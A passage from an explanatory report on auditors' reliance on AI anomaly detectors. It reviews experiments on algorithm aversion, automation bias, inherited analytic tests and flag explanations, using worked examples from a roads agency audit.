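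The patent's value depended on future gas prices. Some auditors saw four volatile, diverging forecasts, and others saw four steadier ones with the same average. With the volatile forecasts, auditors proposed an average further reduction of $6.59 million when the software could learn and $4.97 million when it was static. With the steadier forecasts, the averages were $5.74 million and $6.73 million respectively, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

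The researchers call the difference between $6.59 million and $4.97 million strong support for their prediction that auditors favour learning algorithms when uncertainty is high. But the p-value was 0.06 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double it, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Auditors in the learning group also read that their software could improve over time and discover new predictors. This makes it sound like a better product, although the researchers described the testing and expert input identically for both kinds of software.

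Their second experiment used 145 people recruited online, all with at least an undergraduate business degree. Each participant estimated the patent's value, saw a software estimate that was 20% lower, and could then revise their own. When forecasts were uncertain, participants again gave more weight to advice from a learning algorithm. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred a person to both kinds of software.

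A weekend rule is static in this sense, and a detector that retrains on auditors' judgments learns. Both experiments concerned estimates, so they don't show whether auditors would pursue more flags from a detector that learns. Such a preference could also mislead auditors. In the ledger experiment with feedback, the detector found more anomalies after retraining, but few new types.

### Advice that threatens an auditor's expertise

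Experienced auditors may discount AI because it makes their own skills seem less valuable. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in experiments with highly experienced auditors. The participants first ranked their professional skills, generally putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. The researchers then asked them to write about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills.

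Next, the auditors evaluated a discount rate, the percentage a company uses to convert future income into a present value. Management had chosen an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion in every version, but relied on AI more heavily in some.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice, and in a second experiment they gave AI-reliant advice more weight than auditors in a neutral group did.

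Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent algorithm aversion can be self-protection. Their experiment supports this better than a survey could because it randomly varied the writing task and showed that auditors' state of mind affected how they used the same advice. But the task made people dwell on their weaknesses just before receiving the advice, which may rarely happen during a normal audit. The results show that a threat to expertise can cause discounting, but not how much everyday discounting it explains.

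The article recommends that firms have auditors reflect on their strengths, alongside training in AI. In the experiments, the specialist's advice was always good, so relying on it more was always an improvement. They don't show whether auditors who feel confident would also accept more bad advice. An office that wants its staff to follow flags only when they are right would need to test the reflection exercise on false positives as well.

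Peecher and colleagues also mention a Caseware survey in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. The researchers' experiments don't show that these auditors are being defensive, and auditors who feel threatened by a tool may still be right about its risks.

### Evidence against a general aversion

People do not always prefer human advice. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 349 people in the UK, recruited online, judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Everyone saw the same answers, but some read that they came from economists, others read that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group received no information about the source. Participants earned an extra £0.50 for each correct judgment.

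Some participants received questions with clear mathematical answers, and others questions that required more judgment. Antoniou expected people to favour the economists on the judgment questions, but found no significant difference between the sources on either kind.

She scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they judged incorrect from the number they judged correct. For the mathematical questions, a formal test indicated that scores for the two sources differed by less than 1.5. Judging one more answer correct instead of incorrect raises the score by two, so a gap of 1.5 is three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. A smaller aversion could have gone undetected. For the questions requiring judgment, where she had expected aversion, she found no significant effect but did not run this stricter test.

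The participants were members of the public evaluating answers, not auditors deciding whether to challenge a client, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Commerford and colleagues. But it is evidence against treating algorithm aversion as a fixed human trait. Antoniou also cites research in which people choosing a financial intermediary cared mainly about returns, and other work in which people preferred algorithms to humans.

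Auditors can also favour automated tools. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment whose results the researchers attribute to a halo effect, in which a favourable impression of a tool's sophistication influences other judgments. The researchers linked the effect to tools that reach the client's preferred conclusion. It disappeared when a supervisor had warned that auditors were not sensitive enough to evidence of misstatement. Commerford and colleagues found that auditors gave less weight to AI evidence that contradicted the client. Both patterns could partly reflect a preference for whichever source causes less conflict with the client.

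### Telling bias from sound judgment

Antoniou's model separates two reasons for favouring a human source. The evaluator may believe that humans are more able on average, or may simply dislike accepting work from a machine:

$\text{aversion} = \frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q+\tau_\eta}(\mu_H-\mu_A) + (c_A-c_H)$

The two μ terms are the evaluator's beliefs about the average ability of humans (H) and algorithms (A), and the two c terms are her dislike of accepting work from each. The fraction multiplying the beliefs depends on how precise her prior expectations are, τ<sub>q</sub>, relative to what she learns from the work itself, τ<sub>η</sub>. If the work is three times as informative as her expectations, the fraction is one quarter, so her beliefs have a quarter of their full effect. As the work becomes perfectly informative, the effect of her beliefs disappears, leaving only her dislike.

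If the model applies to flags, an auditor's opinion of the detector should matter most before she opens a file. When the roads agency's team chooses 60 entries from 1,900, it has little else to base the choice on. Once an auditor has the delivery note and both invoices, her opinion of the weekend rule should hardly matter. But an estimate of loan losses remains uncertain even after she has read everything, so beliefs about the source can affect the final figure.

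An auditor who discounts a machine because she believes it is less accurate is biased only if that belief is wrong or goes further than the evidence supports. The auditors in the bank experiment read the same description of accuracy for both sources, so treating them differently was inconsistent with that description. Still, a reasonable auditor might trust such assurances less about a new system than about specialists her firm has used for years.

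False positives and distrust of machines may also reinforce each other. Antoniou cites experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when humans made as many or more. If auditors react to flags the same way, 40 false positives from a detector would damage their trust more than 40 unfounded suspicions from a colleague.

Barr-Pulliam and colleagues varied a tool's false-positive rate, while Commerford and colleagues compared a machine with human specialists. An experiment could separate auditors' response to false positives from algorithm aversion by giving two groups the same series of flags, including false positives, and telling one group that the flags came from software and the other that they came from a colleague. If the number of flags pursued fell equally in both groups, auditors would be responding to the errors. If it fell more in the software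 group, the extra drop would be algorithm aversion.

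## When auditors trust a tool too much

The auditors in the bank experiment gave a machine's evidence less weight than a specialist's, but auditors can also give a machine's evidence too much weight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. When an auditor reviews flags, this bias could lead her to look for evidence in too few places or to examine what she finds too superficially.

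### How a list of flags can narrow an audit

At the roads agency, the software divides the ledger into flagged and unflagged entries before anyone opens a file. This makes auditors more likely to start by asking which of the 1,900 flagged entries to read. Without flags, they might start by asking how someone could cheat at a roads agency, and splitting orders to avoid a tender would be an obvious answer. Choosing among flagged entries is easier, but it won't lead anyone to think of split orders, because none of the detectors checks for them.

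In *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, Seow (2011) compared two computer aids for reviewing internal controls, the procedures an organization uses to prevent errors and fraud. The more restrictive aid made users respond to each control on a list. The other offered a similar list but let users write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the restrictive aid were worse at identifying problems that it did not prompt them to consider. A screen that shows flagged entries one at a time and asks for a decision on each is much like the restrictive aid.

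Entries without a flag can also feel as if someone has checked them. Suppose an auditor working alone would spot 60% of the wrong payments in the files she reads, and the detector flags 80% of them. If a is her own detection rate, r is the detector's recall and their misses are unrelated, the share they catch together is:

$\text{share caught} = 1 - (1-r)(1-a)$

An auditor who uses the tool and still searches as carefully as before would catch 92% of wrong payments. If she looks only at the flags, she would catch 80%, which is still more than she would catch alone. At an auditee with poor records, where the detector flags only 60% of wrong payments, a careful auditor with the tool would catch 84%. One who looks only at the flags would catch 60%, the same as she would without the software, and with any worse data she would do better without it. The real gain from a careful search is probably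 smaller, because a payment that looks ordinary to a detector often looks ordinary to a person too.

A high score may also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments toward it. An auditor may see a missing signature on the gravel order as confirmation of fraud if the payment scores 0.97, but as a busy office's oversight if it scores 0.12. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found anchoring in a different kind of audit, in which people tested AI systems for faults. An assistant's suggestions gave testers new ideas but could also anchor what they tried next, and testers often accepted an automated detector's output with little change. The assistance still raised the success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, so a tool can improve results overall even when its users question it too little.

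Lack of time makes overreliance worse. In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) review research on complacency, or checking an automated system less often than one should. People become more complacent when they have other tasks to do and when the system has worked well for a long time. An audit team near its reporting deadline, with a detector that performed well last year, meets both conditions.

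### What the accounting experiments measured

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less skeptical of work done by automated tools than of the same work done by a member of the audit team. Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions* specifies that this result concerns structured tasks. Peters also tested whether using automation made auditors less vigilant in the next task and found no evidence that it did.

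Auditors can be less skeptical of a tool without relying on it too much. Software doesn't get tired or skip a row, so an auditor could reasonably expect it to make fewer slips than a junior colleague in a routine comparison of invoices and orders. An experiment can show that auditors trust a tool too much only if the tool's work contains mistakes.

Koreff (2022), in *Are auditors' reliance on conclusions from data analytics impacted by different data*, measured how many hours auditors added to an audit budget after data analysis pointed to a risk. Some auditors saw results from an anomaly model and others from a predictive model, based on either financial or nonfinancial data. Auditors added more hours in response to the predictive model than to the anomaly model when the data were financial, but the reverse was true when the data were nonfinancial. Brazel and Koreff (2022), in *Practitioner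 Summary*, add that the type of data did not affect the hours added when the warning came from an anomaly model.

Auditors in this experiment did not treat all warnings alike. But nobody knows how many extra hours were warranted, so the auditors may have relied too much on some models, relied too little on others, or distinguished sensibly between them.

Reliance also seems to rise with the stakes. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) reports an experiment in which 118 audit practitioners followed a decision aid more when the risk of a lawsuit was high or the client's internal controls were risky. The researchers worried that legal and regulatory pressure could create a checklist mentality, in which auditors give up their own judgment for the sake of compliance. An auditor who expects to defend her work in court may find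 it easier to explain following the aid than overruling it, and so may rely on it most in the cases that most need her own judgment.

Only one of these four experiments, Seow's, tested omission errors, and its participants were novices reviewing internal controls. None of the four gave practicing auditors a ledger containing wrong entries that the tool had not flagged and counted how many they missed.

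There also appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that deliberately gave practicing auditors wrong AI output. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. They expect automation to reduce auditors' motivation and therefore the quality of their judgment in a later task. But they chose a task that the AI can do well enough without help, so the experiments won't show whether auditors catch its mistakes.

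### Expert systems and the theory of technology dominance

Concern about over-reliance in auditing goes back to expert systems, programs that aim to make a specialist's knowledge available to others. In the 1980s, the major professional services firms promoted them as a way to cut labor costs and share expertise. About a decade later, the firms had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why the systems had so little success and how firms could use them better.

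The first part of the theory concerns when professionals rely on a system. It has four factors:

- **Experience.** Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less of it rely on the system more.
- **Task complexity.** Experienced people rely on the system more when the task is harder.
- **Familiarity.** When experienced people face a complex task, they rely more on a system they know.
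- **Cognitive fit.** They also rely more on a system that works through the problem much as they would.

A trainee who has never seen a gravel invoice has little besides the score to judge one by. An experienced auditor may ignore the score on a simple payment but use it for a contract with forty amendments, if she has worked with the tool before and its method resembles her own reasoning.

According to the theory, reliance causes harm when the user's expertise doesn't match the system's. A novice using an expert-level system may enter poor information and can't tell when the answer is unreasonable. An expert can use the same system as an "electronic colleague", weighing its advice against her own judgment.

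The studies that Sutton and colleagues review mostly support the first part. One analysis of more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments supported all four factors, though it measured the complexity of the decision aid instead of the task. In bankruptcy work, a system increased bias among novices, while experts used it to reduce their own. Physicians using a diagnostic system abandoned their own diagnosis when it was not among the system's options, and in 5.2% of all cases they gave up a correct diagnosis. More experienced physicians were less affected.

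Seow (2009), a different author from the Seow of the internal-control study, found the opposite pattern in an experiment on fraud risk, *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*. A decision aid improved the performance of inexperienced students and harmed that of directors with high technical knowledge.

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results for experts have been more questionable. They attribute this to systems that were not collaborative, meaning the user did not share control of the decision. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can always call a system uncollaborative after it has harmed an expert. A ranked list of flags isn't very collaborative either, so the theory gives little reason to think that experience alone will protect auditors who use one.

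### Losing the skill to work without flags

The theory also predicts that long use of a system erodes the skill it replaces. Experienced people get out of practice, and newcomers do the work without learning how it is done. Sutton and colleagues describe several studies that fit this prediction:

| Who | What happened | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Management accountants | Those who learned with a computerized knowledge system did better at first than those who used printed materials, but remembered less several weeks later | A short experiment, outside auditing |
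| Audit seniors | Those from firms with highly restrictive audit software were worse at identifying risks by hand | The firms may differ in other ways |
| Corporate finance staff | They could no longer do a tax task competently when the company withdrew the system that had done it for several years | One organization |

The study of audit seniors is the closest to flag review, but a firm that chooses restrictive software may also recruit or train its staff differently. The study of accountants provides better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled how the accountants learned. Together the studies make skill loss a reasonable worry, though none followed auditors before and after their office introduced anomaly flags.

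Interviews and surveys also suggest that relying on decision tools can weaken auditors' expertise. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, found qualitative evidence linking dependence on a decision aid, and time spent using it, to lower auditor knowledge. Researchers who surveyed Danish auditors warn in an article from the University of Southern Denmark that using digital decision tools too much for too long can increase the risk of poor decisions and deskill professionals. Such evidence relies partly on people's impressions, and senior auditors may have thought that juniors knew too little long before the software was introduced.

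Junior auditors may be the last to notice gaps in their own skills. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) describe a study of a major audit firm where novices thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the software made tasks so easy. Experienced auditors at the same firm felt that the system stopped them from using their knowledge to decide where to focus.

The skill most at risk in flag review is recognizing a problem that nobody has pointed out. A junior auditor who has only worked from lists of flags may not know what a split order looks like, yet she could be the only person who opens the file containing one.

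### Resisting flags but accepting all-clears

Peters found that auditors were less skeptical of automated work than of a colleague's, while Commerford and colleagues found that auditors gave less weight to evidence from AI than to evidence from a specialist. Both studies held the work or evidence constant and changed its source, so a general attitude toward machines can't easily explain both results.

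One possible explanation is that auditors respond to what the output requires them to do. The AI evidence in the bank case called for a large correction that the client opposed. Relying on a completed automated procedure, by contrast, saves work. Flags and all-clears differ in the same way:

| Tool's output | If the auditor accepts it | If she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | She has to get documents, ask questions and perhaps argue with the auditee | She writes a short reason and moves on |
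| No flag | She moves on | She has to search without knowing where to look |

The same auditor might therefore dismiss a flag that adds work and accept an all-clear that saves work. An office whose staff dismiss most flags couldn't conclude that they are skeptical of the tool in general. This is an inference, because none of these studies gave the same auditors both kinds of output.

Some evidence suggests that auditors trust a tool more when its result is convenient. In an experiment on the halo effect of sophisticated tools, some auditors heard that their supervisor thought they had been too sensitive to signs of impairment, a loss in an asset's value. According to Accounting Today, these auditors then expected a better evaluation for reaching the client's preferred conclusion when the tool was more sophisticated. Auditors have also treated a weak analytical test as stronger evidence when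 its result agreed with the client's figures. That test involved no AI, so auditors may partly be favoring convenient results from any source.

The kind of task may also explain the difference. Peters's result concerns structured work, while the bank case involves a complex estimate, so auditors may trust machines with routine procedures but distrust them on tasks that require judgment.

Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as either human or AI. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. People can therefore over-rely on a machine's harsh verdict as well as a favorable one. But correcting a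 score probably takes the same effort in either direction, so the experiment doesn't test whether people accept output that saves them work.

A test could give auditors the results of one structured task, such as matching invoices to orders, and vary whether software or a colleague did the matching and whether the result was a list of exceptions or a clean report. Some results would have to be wrong. If auditors questioned software less than a colleague only when the report was clean, saving work or avoiding conflict would be the better explanation. If they questioned software less in both cases, the structure of the task would be the better explanation.

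### Remedies and their costs

Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An audit office can change all three to some extent.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the tool's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance among people, though its own experiments test language models. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cautions that the benefit may not carry over unchanged to accounting. Mandatory checks can use up scarce time, become a ritual, or make someone more attached to a mistaken first view.

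In flag review, hiding the score doesn't hide the flag, because the auditor knows that every entry on her list was flagged. The office could mix in random unflagged entries, but they would take the place of flagged ones. If 10 of the 60 entries reviewed at auditee A were random unflagged ones, the team would expect to find about 6.9 wrong entries among the other 50, compared with 8.3 in a full list of 60 flags. The chance that the 10 random entries included a wrong one would be only about 0.4%. They would be useful because they would make auditors judge each file on its documents.

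Seeded errors, like those in the reliance drills Hunter and colleagues propose, would also give auditors practice if the office then showed them which unflagged payments they had missed. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes auditors more careful in later audits or only more likely to reject correct flags.

Peters tested a cheaper remedy, which put auditors in a counterarguing mindset, a readiness to think of arguments against what they are told. This reduced how much automation weakened their skepticism. An office could ask auditors to give one reason why an all-clear might be wrong before they close a file, though after many files they may start pasting in the same answer. More skepticism also means more time spent on sound payments, so the office would need to check whether the exercise helps auditors find more errors.

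Warnings and explanations have had mixed results outside auditing. Warning people that an AI can be wrong has made them less likely to follow its mistakes, but in one set of tests people given both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people working alone. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. If the reason given for a flag is "posted on a Saturday", an auditor can check it in seconds, but that doesn't help her judge whether the payment is lawful.

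Other remedies change how the office organizes the work. Barr-Pulliam et al. recommend separating the identification of audit evidence from its collection and testing. An office could apply this by having one auditor choose which flags to pursue and another read the documents without seeing the scores. Before anyone sees the list, the team could also write down how the roads agency might break the rules. This takes perhaps an hour per audit and would probably lead the team to consider split orders. Seow's results make this step worth trying, but his experiment did not test it.

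Some of these steps will be unpopular. Sutton and colleagues reject slowing down software to make users think more, because professional firms depend on efficient work. They also cite evidence that novices prefer restrictive systems that lead them through a task. Yet they warn that experts who can choose when to leave a decision to the system will eventually stop taking part. An office worried about lost skills could therefore set aside a fixed part of each audit for work without flags, accepting that it will take longer.

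## Tools the auditor did not build or cannot inspect

An auditor who wants to search what a detector doesn't cover has to know what it checks. At the roads agency, this is easy for the weekend rule, which anyone can read. Other detectors are opaque models, meaning the auditor cannot inspect how they produce a flag. Others are simple, but the person who wrote them never explained them.

### Complex models, vendors' secrets and missing notes

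Some models are too complex for an auditor to see why they gave a transaction a particular score, even when her office owns the model and has all its parameters. An autoencoder with 17 hidden layers, for example, has no readable rule that salt purchases in July are unusual. Software that traces a score back to particular fields can recover part of the reason. The office could also choose a simpler detector, such as HBOS (histogram-based outlier score), whose arithmetic she can check by hand.

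A vendor may sell a tool but keep its formula, thresholds and training data secret, even if the formula is as simple as flagging weekend transactions. An audit office has the best chance of getting this information before it signs the contract, when it can insist on documentation, a right of inspection and notice of any changes. If the vendor refuses, the office can still run a ledger with planted errors through the tool and see which ones it flags. This gives some idea of what the tool catches, though the results may no longer hold after the next update.

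The script for a colleague's undocumented test may be available in a shared folder, but the auditor still lacks the reasoning behind it. For example, the auditor may not know why the script skips payments under €500, or whether its author knew that the supplier codes changed in October. A memo would supply this information, as would an hour's conversation with the author if they still work there.

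These obstacles can overlap. If a vendor's product is a deep network, an office that gets access to the code will still have a model it can't interpret. An office benefits from identifying which obstacles it faces before paying for a remedy, because explanation software can't replace a missing memo.

### Five charts and a colleague called Sam

The most direct evidence on inherited tests comes from Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*. They gave 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands a case about a fictional sporting-goods company. Each auditor estimated what the company's sales should have been, compared the estimate with the recorded figure and decided whether to do more testing.

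Most of the auditors had five line charts. Four compared sales with the previous year, the parent group, the industry and the budget, and supported the reported growth. The fifth showed a sharp fall in non-financial measures such as the numbers of customers and employees, which is a warning sign of fraud.

The researchers randomly varied where the charts came from. One group helped develop them. These auditors wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, and read that they had spent 20 hours on the work. They also built one chart in Excel, which took five to ten minutes. That chart did not contain the warning. A second group read that Sam, another senior auditor, had made the charts. A third group also received Sam's memo, which listed the data sources, the hours spent and the five charts.

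The working paper has two more conditions. In the first, auditors who read the memo also had to imagine how they would feel in Sam's place, under the stress of developing the charts. Their responses did not differ from those of the other memo readers, so the researchers combined the two groups. In the second, auditors had no charts, only the underlying figures, which the other groups could also consult. All the auditors who had charts saw the same final versions, and every group read that the work was about to go over budget and a deadline was approaching.

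| | Auditors | Wanted more testing | Raised the warning | Mentioned the warning when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% |
| Had no charts | 34 | – | 53% | 41% |

An auditor counted as raising the warning if she would tell her manager about it, ask the client's management about it, or do further tests to investigate it.

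The gap between 54% and 26% is the study's best-known result. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 50 percentage points. The percentages also include auditors who wanted additional testing of any kind. Only seven of the 19 such auditors in the development group, and two of the nine in the group that inherited the charts without a memo, described tests or questions about the falling non-financial measures.

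NC State's release on the study, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, says that the 54% also went to their boss or to company management. In the working paper, however, only 37% of that group raised the warning in any way, compared with 21% of those with inherited charts, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The evidence that inheriting a test makes auditors less willing to do more work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less likely to raise a fraud warning.

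The memo had the opposite pattern. Auditors who read it were clearly more likely to raise the warning (47% against 21%), but the difference in additional testing (34% against 26%) could easily be due to chance. An office therefore has good reason to try a memo if it wants staff to speak up about a flag, but less reason if it wants them to do more testing.

The auditors who had no charts raised the warning more than twice as often as those who inherited charts, even though one of the inherited charts displayed it. Auditors without charts may have looked harder. They spent almost 13 minutes on the data and opened the raw figures 4.4 times on average, compared with about 9 minutes and 2.5 times for auditors who had helped develop the charts. For that last group, the charts saved time without clearly reducing their skepticism.

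### Feeling that a test is one's own

Li and colleagues explain their results with psychological ownership, people's feeling that something is "mine", whether or not they legally own it. People can develop this feeling by controlling something, knowing it closely or putting time and effort into it. Someone who feels that a test is hers also feels responsible for following up its results. An auditor who inherits a test may have none of these connections to it, and a memo can give her only the knowledge.

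Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.63 for those who inherited them. A statistical analysis linked the lower ownership to less additional testing. The groups did not differ in how reliable they thought the charts were, and nearly equal shares mentioned the warning afterwards. The auditors who inherited the charts apparently saw the warning about as often but did less about it. Neither algorithm aversion nor a history of false positives would explain that.

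Ownership explains the memo's effect less well, since the memo did not significantly increase the feeling of ownership overall. Among auditors with above-average empathy, 55% of those with the memo raised the warning, compared with 11% of those without it. Among the rest, the shares were 38% and 33%. The researchers suggest that empathetic readers identified with Sam and so felt more attached to the charts. But the 11% was only two people, so this result needs repeating.

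Sam's memo may have helped for a simpler reason than ownership. It named non-financial measures as a data source and listed the chart that compared them with sales growth, so auditors who read it had more reason to look at that chart, whatever they felt about Sam. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) attribute both the harm from inheriting and the benefit of the memo to ownership in the published version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some auditors a memo that describes the hours and effort but doesn't list the charts.

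### When a central team builds the detector

Audit practitioners told Li and colleagues that a central analytics team often runs the first tests on the full set of transactions and then passes the anomalies to the audit team. If a national audit office has a data unit that does this, an auditor at the roads agency would receive a list of 1,900 flagged entries and a deadline, without having chosen the columns, the model or the threshold.

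Sam was a colleague of the same rank on the same audit, so the experiment did not test this arrangement. The effect could be stronger with a distant data unit, because the auditor can't easily ask questions, or weaker if she has more respect for specialists. Li and colleagues leave this open, and also don't settle what happens with tests handed down from earlier years, whose creators may have left. The effect of inheriting appeared only among auditors with more experience of data visualization, which suggests it won't simply fade as staff get used to such tools.

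Few offices could have every audit team build its own autoencoder, but an office could let each team make some of the choices, such as adding a rule about split orders or deciding how to divide the review budget between accounts. This would give auditors some control over the test, which Sam's memo could not do. It is unknown whether such a small share in the work would be enough, though the participants in the experiment did little more than answer three questions and draw a line graph.

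More ownership might not always be good. The warning in the experiment deserved a response, so taking more action counted as better performance. An auditor who feels that a detector is hers might also waste time on its false positives or be slow to admit that it misses anomalies.

Sam's memo was largely a record of sources and hours. A memo about a detector could be more useful if it listed the bodies and months in the data, the fields that failed reliability checks, the reason for the threshold and the types of error that the detector missed in trials. The missed error types matter most for omissions. If the agency's team had read that no detector compares order numbers across payments, someone might have thought to compare them.

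### What an explanation of one flag can contain

A memo describes the whole test, but an auditor reviewing a flagged payment also wants to know why the software flagged it. If the software used a fixed rule, the explanation is the condition that the payment met. If it used a learned score, software can show which fields most affected the score and which normal entries are most similar to the payment.

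In an autoencoder, the score comes from the difference between each value and the network's copy of it, so the software can divide the total by field:

$\text{share of field } j = \frac{\sum_{i \in j}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}$

Here x is a value in the entry and x̂ is the network's copy. The top sum covers one field's columns, and the bottom sum covers all columns.

Suppose the detector gives a high score to a €9,400 payment for road salt. The explanation might look like this:

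| Field | Value in the entry | Network's copy | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Payroll clerk | Accounts clerk | 52% |
| Month | July | December | 33% |
| Amount | €9,400 | €9,100 | 3% |
| Account | Road salt | Road salt | 2% |
| All other fields | | | 10% |

Next to this, the software lists the three most similar normal entries. They are salt payments of €8,900, €9,250 and €9,800, which the accounts clerk posted in November, December and January.

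The auditor can now see that the amount and the account are ordinary, and that she should ask why someone from payroll bought salt in summer. Perhaps the agency stocks up in July, when salt is cheaper, and the payroll clerk was covering for a colleague on holiday. She could check this in a few minutes with a delivery note and a staff rota. If no salt arrived, the case is much more serious. With only a score of 0.91, she would have to guess where to begin.

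The shares can mislead, however, because the network rebuilds all the fields together and a mistake in one can show up as an error in another. If someone entered the wrong account, the network might reproduce that account but get the user wrong, because that user normally appears with a different account. The similar entries offer some protection, because an auditor who knows the agency may see that they aren't comparable.

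Even a perfect breakdown of an anomaly score shows only why the score is high, not whether the payment was lawful. It also does not help with unflagged entries, because auditors ask for explanations only when an entry is flagged.

### Specific reasons and past performance

Experiments on how auditors respond to explanations have mostly concerned estimates. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about a fictional insurance company that had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's own evidence pointed to $588 million. The company and the audit firm differed mainly on how much people would travel after the pandemic, because more travel leads to more accidents. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, and the audit firm's evidence was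 based on travel staying 10% below.

The researchers attributed that evidence to either an AI system or human specialists. Some managers received a brief outline of the method and assumptions. Others received the same outline with an added section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast. The managers then proposed these average corrections, in millions of dollars:

| Source | Brief explanation | Specific explanation |
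|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.76 | 16.66 |
| Human specialists | 19.20 | 15.74 |

Managers gave AI evidence less weight than human evidence when the explanation was brief, much as auditors had in the earlier bank experiment. The gap nearly disappeared when the explanation was specific. The researchers suggest that people who have little detail to consider rely on simple cues, such as whether the source is human, and that more detail lets them judge the evidence itself.

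With the specific explanation, reliance on the AI rose and reliance on the specialists fell, perhaps because the extra detail showed how uncertain any travel forecast is. Managers did not rely more on the evidence in general, since the average of the two groups was about $16 million with either version of the explanation.

Neither change is significant at the 5% level on its own (one-tailed p = 0.10 for the AI system and 0.13 for the specialists). The planned test of the whole pattern was significant (p = 0.04), but it gave no weight to the two groups with specific explanations, so it effectively compared only the two groups with brief ones. A separate test of whether the explanation worked differently for the two sources was borderline (one-tailed p = 0.05). The experiment gives fair evidence that auditors discount a poorly explained AI system, and weaker evidence that a better explanation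 prevents this.

An office can also tell auditors how well a tool has performed in the past. *Through the Looking Glass*, a doctoral dissertation by Watson (2024), tested the effects of giving participants this information and of explaining how an AI tool worked. Participants were more inclined to rely on the tool when they learned about its past performance. Explaining how it worked had no significant effect, but Watson attributes this to low statistical power, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

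Past performance is especially useful when a vendor won't reveal its method, because an office can keep its own record of how many flags proved right. But an accurate record may discourage auditors, since at auditee B it would show that 42 flags in 43 are false positives. The office should also keep separate records for each auditee, because A's figure of one in seven would mislead B's auditors. A record of reviewed flags also leaves out the errors that the tool misses.

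### Persuading auditors or helping them catch errors

Watson aimed to increase reliance on AI, and Commerford and Holman measured how much managers relied on the evidence. Neither result shows whether an explanation would help an auditor notice that a tool is wrong. In the insurance case, the AI system made no obvious mistake for a careful reader to find.

An explanation that merely persuades makes an auditor more likely to agree with every flag. A helpful one makes her more likely to agree with correct flags and less likely to agree with false positives. In an invented test, an auditor reviews 70 flags, of which 10 are right, and decides which to report as problems:

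| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags reported (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| False positives reported (of 60) | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 | 2.49 |

With the persuasive explanation, the auditor would wrongly accuse 18 people or firms and become slightly worse at telling problems from sound entries. The two explanations would still look equally good if the office counted only correct flags.

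Outside auditing, explanations have sometimes increased over-reliance, but they can reduce it when the tool's output is easy to check. The salt explanation may meet that condition because it raises two questions that the auditor can answer from a delivery note and a staff rota. Saying that the payment "deviates from learned patterns" sounds technical but gives the auditor nothing to check.

An office could run its own test with files from closed audits. One group of auditors would see flags without explanations, a second would see flags with the real explanations, and a third would see flags with explanations that name fields at random. If auditors accepted as many flags with random explanations as with real ones, the explanations would be working mainly by persuasion. The office would need to tell the third group afterwards that their explanations were random.

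### What to tell the bodies being audited

Auditors need to understand a detector, but how much auditees should know about it is a separate question. One reason for secrecy is that an agency that knows the detector ignores payments under €500 can keep its suspicious payments below that amount. But secrecy may also change how people cheat.

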